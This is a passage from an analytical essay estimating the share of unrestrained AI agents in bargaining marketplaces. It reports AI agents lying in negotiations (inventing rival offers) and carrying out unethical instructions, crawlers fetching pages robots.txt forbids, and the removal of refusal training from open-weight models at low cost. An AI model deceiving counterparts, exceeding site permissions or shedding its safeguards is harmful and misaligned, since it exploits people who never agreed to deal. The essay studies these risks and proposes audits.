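| Share of developers who use open models | 79% | Most of them use closed models as well | One developer may run thousands of agents |

Let w be the open-weight share of encounters, and let q₁ and q₂ be the unrestrained shares among open-weight and closed agents. The unrestrained share of all encounters is

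w × q₁ + (1 − w) × q₂

If 60% of open-weight agents and 10% of closed ones were unrestrained, the unrestrained share of all agents in use would be 45% with an open-weight share w of 70%, and 17% with w at 14%. If 5% of each kind were unrestrained, the overall share would be 5% for any w. The usage data can be used to estimate only w, and the unrestrained shares of the two kinds, q₁ and q₂, matter at least as much.

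### Models with their refusals removed

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, but people who have the weights can undo this training. The chairmen write that this takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. According to Bot Mutiny, they estimate that it cost $4,400 to cut the share of requests refused by the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

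So cost would not stop a business that wanted such a model. But a low price does not show how many people have paid it, and renamed models are hard to trace here too. The number of customized models is not a good estimate of the number of unrestrained ones, because most customization may be harmless. Airbnb, for instance, adapted one model to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

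Knowing exactly how many models have been modified would not be enough to determine how many agents are unrestrained. Refusal tests typically consist of requests for dangerous help, such as help with a cyberattack. The low truthfulness scores of unmodified models in the haggling experiment suggest that a model can refuse all of these requests and still lie when bargaining, for example by inventing a rival offer for a bicycle. Conversely, a model that refuses nothing may bargain honestly if its user never asks it to lie.

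A few people with such models could still affect many others. In the autumn of 2026, several of South Korea's largest banks were breached within days, and the chairmen cite public reports that the hacking tool used ran on a DeepSeek model. An attacker who can work that quickly has far more encounters than an ordinary user, mostly with parties who never agreed to deal.

### What providers allow and what users ask for

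An agent on an unmodified mainstream model is also unrestrained if its user tells it to exploit people and it complies. Providers' written rules limit this to different degrees. Ao and Wu compare four of them:

- OpenAI's Model Spec contains rules that neither developers nor users can override, and leaves other behavior adjustable.
- Anthropic's constitution for Claude combines a set of "hard constraints" with behavior that businesses and users can change.
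- Google lets developers who use Gemini adjust the filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms.
- xAI's policy emphasizes the user's control, within legal, safety and other limits.

It matters to a counterpart whether a duty of honesty toward outsiders is fixed or adjustable, because only a fixed rule constrains a user who wants to lie. A made-up rival offer would not obviously fall under any of the four filters that Google lets developers adjust. Even a rule that calls for honesty, as Anthropic's does, is weak evidence of conduct, given Claude Opus 4.7's low truthfulness score in the haggling experiment. Such a rule is even weaker evidence when a model has open weights, because the user can change both the model and the software around it.

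Experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, summarized by Ao and Wu, examined how often users want dishonesty. People asked for more of it when they could give a machine a general goal or examples to learn from than when they had to spell out each action. Machine agents were also substantially more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions.

Users of AI agents normally set a goal, such as a good price, and leave the steps to the agent. This is the more tempting of the two conditions. In earlier work, Köbis and colleagues suggested that delegating is tempting because it lets people benefit from unethical behavior while keeping their distance from it.

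Among users of a mainstream model, the unrestrained share is roughly the share who ask for exploitation, openly or through the goals they set, multiplied by the share of those requests that the agent fulfills. To reach the 33% limit in Example A, a third of users would have to ask for exploitation if agents always complied, and two thirds if agents complied half the time. Laboratory rates can't simply replace these shares, because they depend on the experiment's reward for dishonesty and any penalty for it.

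Delegation could increase the number of unrestrained agents and also lower the limit on how many restraint can survive, because users who are further removed from the lie may feel less of the distaste for cheating that helps keep T below R. If delegation raises T from 8 to 9 in Example A and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, p* rises from 67% to 80% and the limit falls from 33% to 20%.

### Crawlers that ignore robots.txt

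Websites use a file called robots.txt to state which pages automated programs may fetch. The file is not legally binding, so it works only if the programs' operators respect it. An operator who ignores it gets content that the site's owner wanted to withhold. People have measured this kind of unrestrained behavior because servers record requests.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of requests from AI bots bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier rate of 3.3%. TollBit monitors bots and licenses content for publishers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports TollBit data for the first half of 2026, in which roughly 15% of identified page-fetching agents in Europe reached pages that robots.txt disallowed.

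The two figures do not form a trend, because the first covers requests from all AI bots, while the second covers only European sites and leaves out the crawlers that gather training data. Both probably miss some violations, since many scrapers pass for human visitors, as Digiday notes. But some operators might argue that fetching one page at a person's request is not crawling, in which case part of the 15% reflects a disagreement about what the file covers.

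Operators also vary widely around these averages. Fernandez (2026), in *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, reports that some agents broke the rule on about half of the sites that had named them, and others on fewer than 15%.

A fourfold rise in the share of requests that break robots.txt could come from operators copying one another, but it could also happen without any operator changing its behavior. Suppose that 10% of bots ignore every robots.txt file and that all bots make equally many requests. If more sites forbid these bots, so that the share of their requests going to forbidden pages rises from 10% to 40%, the share of all requests that break the rule rises from 1% to 4%. At the time, TollBit counted more than four times as many sites blocking or redirecting AI bots as a year before (a 336% increase). Blocking a bot is not the same as listing it in robots.txt,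 so this count does not settle which explanation is right, but it makes the spread of restrictions a plausible alternative to imitation.

The rates do not show whether operators followed each other. That would require evidence of who stopped complying first, and of whether the rivals who stopped afterwards had been losing out. Despite years of competition, the operators with low rates in 2026 had evidently not fully followed the worst ones.

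Crawler operators may not be in a stag hunt either. Ignoring a site's robots.txt file gains an operator extra pages whether or not its rivals comply, so the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, which has no tipping point. Websites responded more clearly, by blocking more bots. A site that blocks every bot also shuts out those that would have respected its wishes, much as a user who drops restraint treats honest and dishonest counterparts alike. TollBit attributes the increase in blocking to the wider use of bot-detection tools, so better technology may explain the increase as well as bad experience does.

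Meanwhile, AI bots are visiting websites more often. According to Digiday, they made one visit for every 50 human visits in the second quarter of 2025 and one for every 31 in the fourth. Even if the rate of violations per visit had stayed constant, websites would have had more violations to deal with.

### Comparing the figures with the limits

The 13% to 15% for crawlers is the closest available figure to a measured rate of broken restraint. If 15% of counterparts in a marketplace for bargaining agents were unrestrained, that share would be below the limit of 1 − p* in both running examples (33% and 60%) and below the limit of 1 − 2p* in Example B (20%). But it would be above the 10% that restraint in Example A survives when users judge by their last 12 deals, and far above the 5.5% limit for the joint task that needs all ten agents. Restraint could therefore survive or collapse at the same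 rate, depending on payoffs and on what users can observe.

We can infer even less from the open-weight figures. If every open-weight agent were unrestrained, a share above 70% would exceed both values of 1 − p*, and restraint should already have collapsed wherever the agents on Vercel's gateway bargain with each other. If nearly all of them were restrained, the same share would not threaten restraint. The usage data don't favor either assumption. At present, we can't justify any conclusion about how near any marketplace is to tipping, including a reassuring one.

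A marketplace could get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of its own deals. It would need to audit about 8,200 deals to estimate the unrestrained share to within one percentage point. That is roughly the precision needed to tell the population that kept its restraint at 30% from the one that collapsed at 32%. Undetected lies add a larger error. If auditors found deception in 13% of deals and believed they caught between 40% and 60% of it, the true share would be between 22% and 33%.

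Such an audit would also count adaptive users who have already given up restraint, so its result would be an upper bound on u. To separate the two groups, the marketplace would have to follow users over time and see whether those who had met an exploiter were more likely to switch to an unrestrained agent. A higher switching rate among them would be direct evidence of unraveling, and it could appear well before the total changed much.

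Audits would need to be repeated often because the models in use change quickly. In July 2026, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway ran on models that had not been there six months earlier, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The share of unrestrained agents could also jump between audits if many agents changed together. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that mathematical models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat the artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together. Agents that run on the same AI model may do so too, and in early December 2026 one version of a DeepSeek model handled 53% of the tokens of the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.
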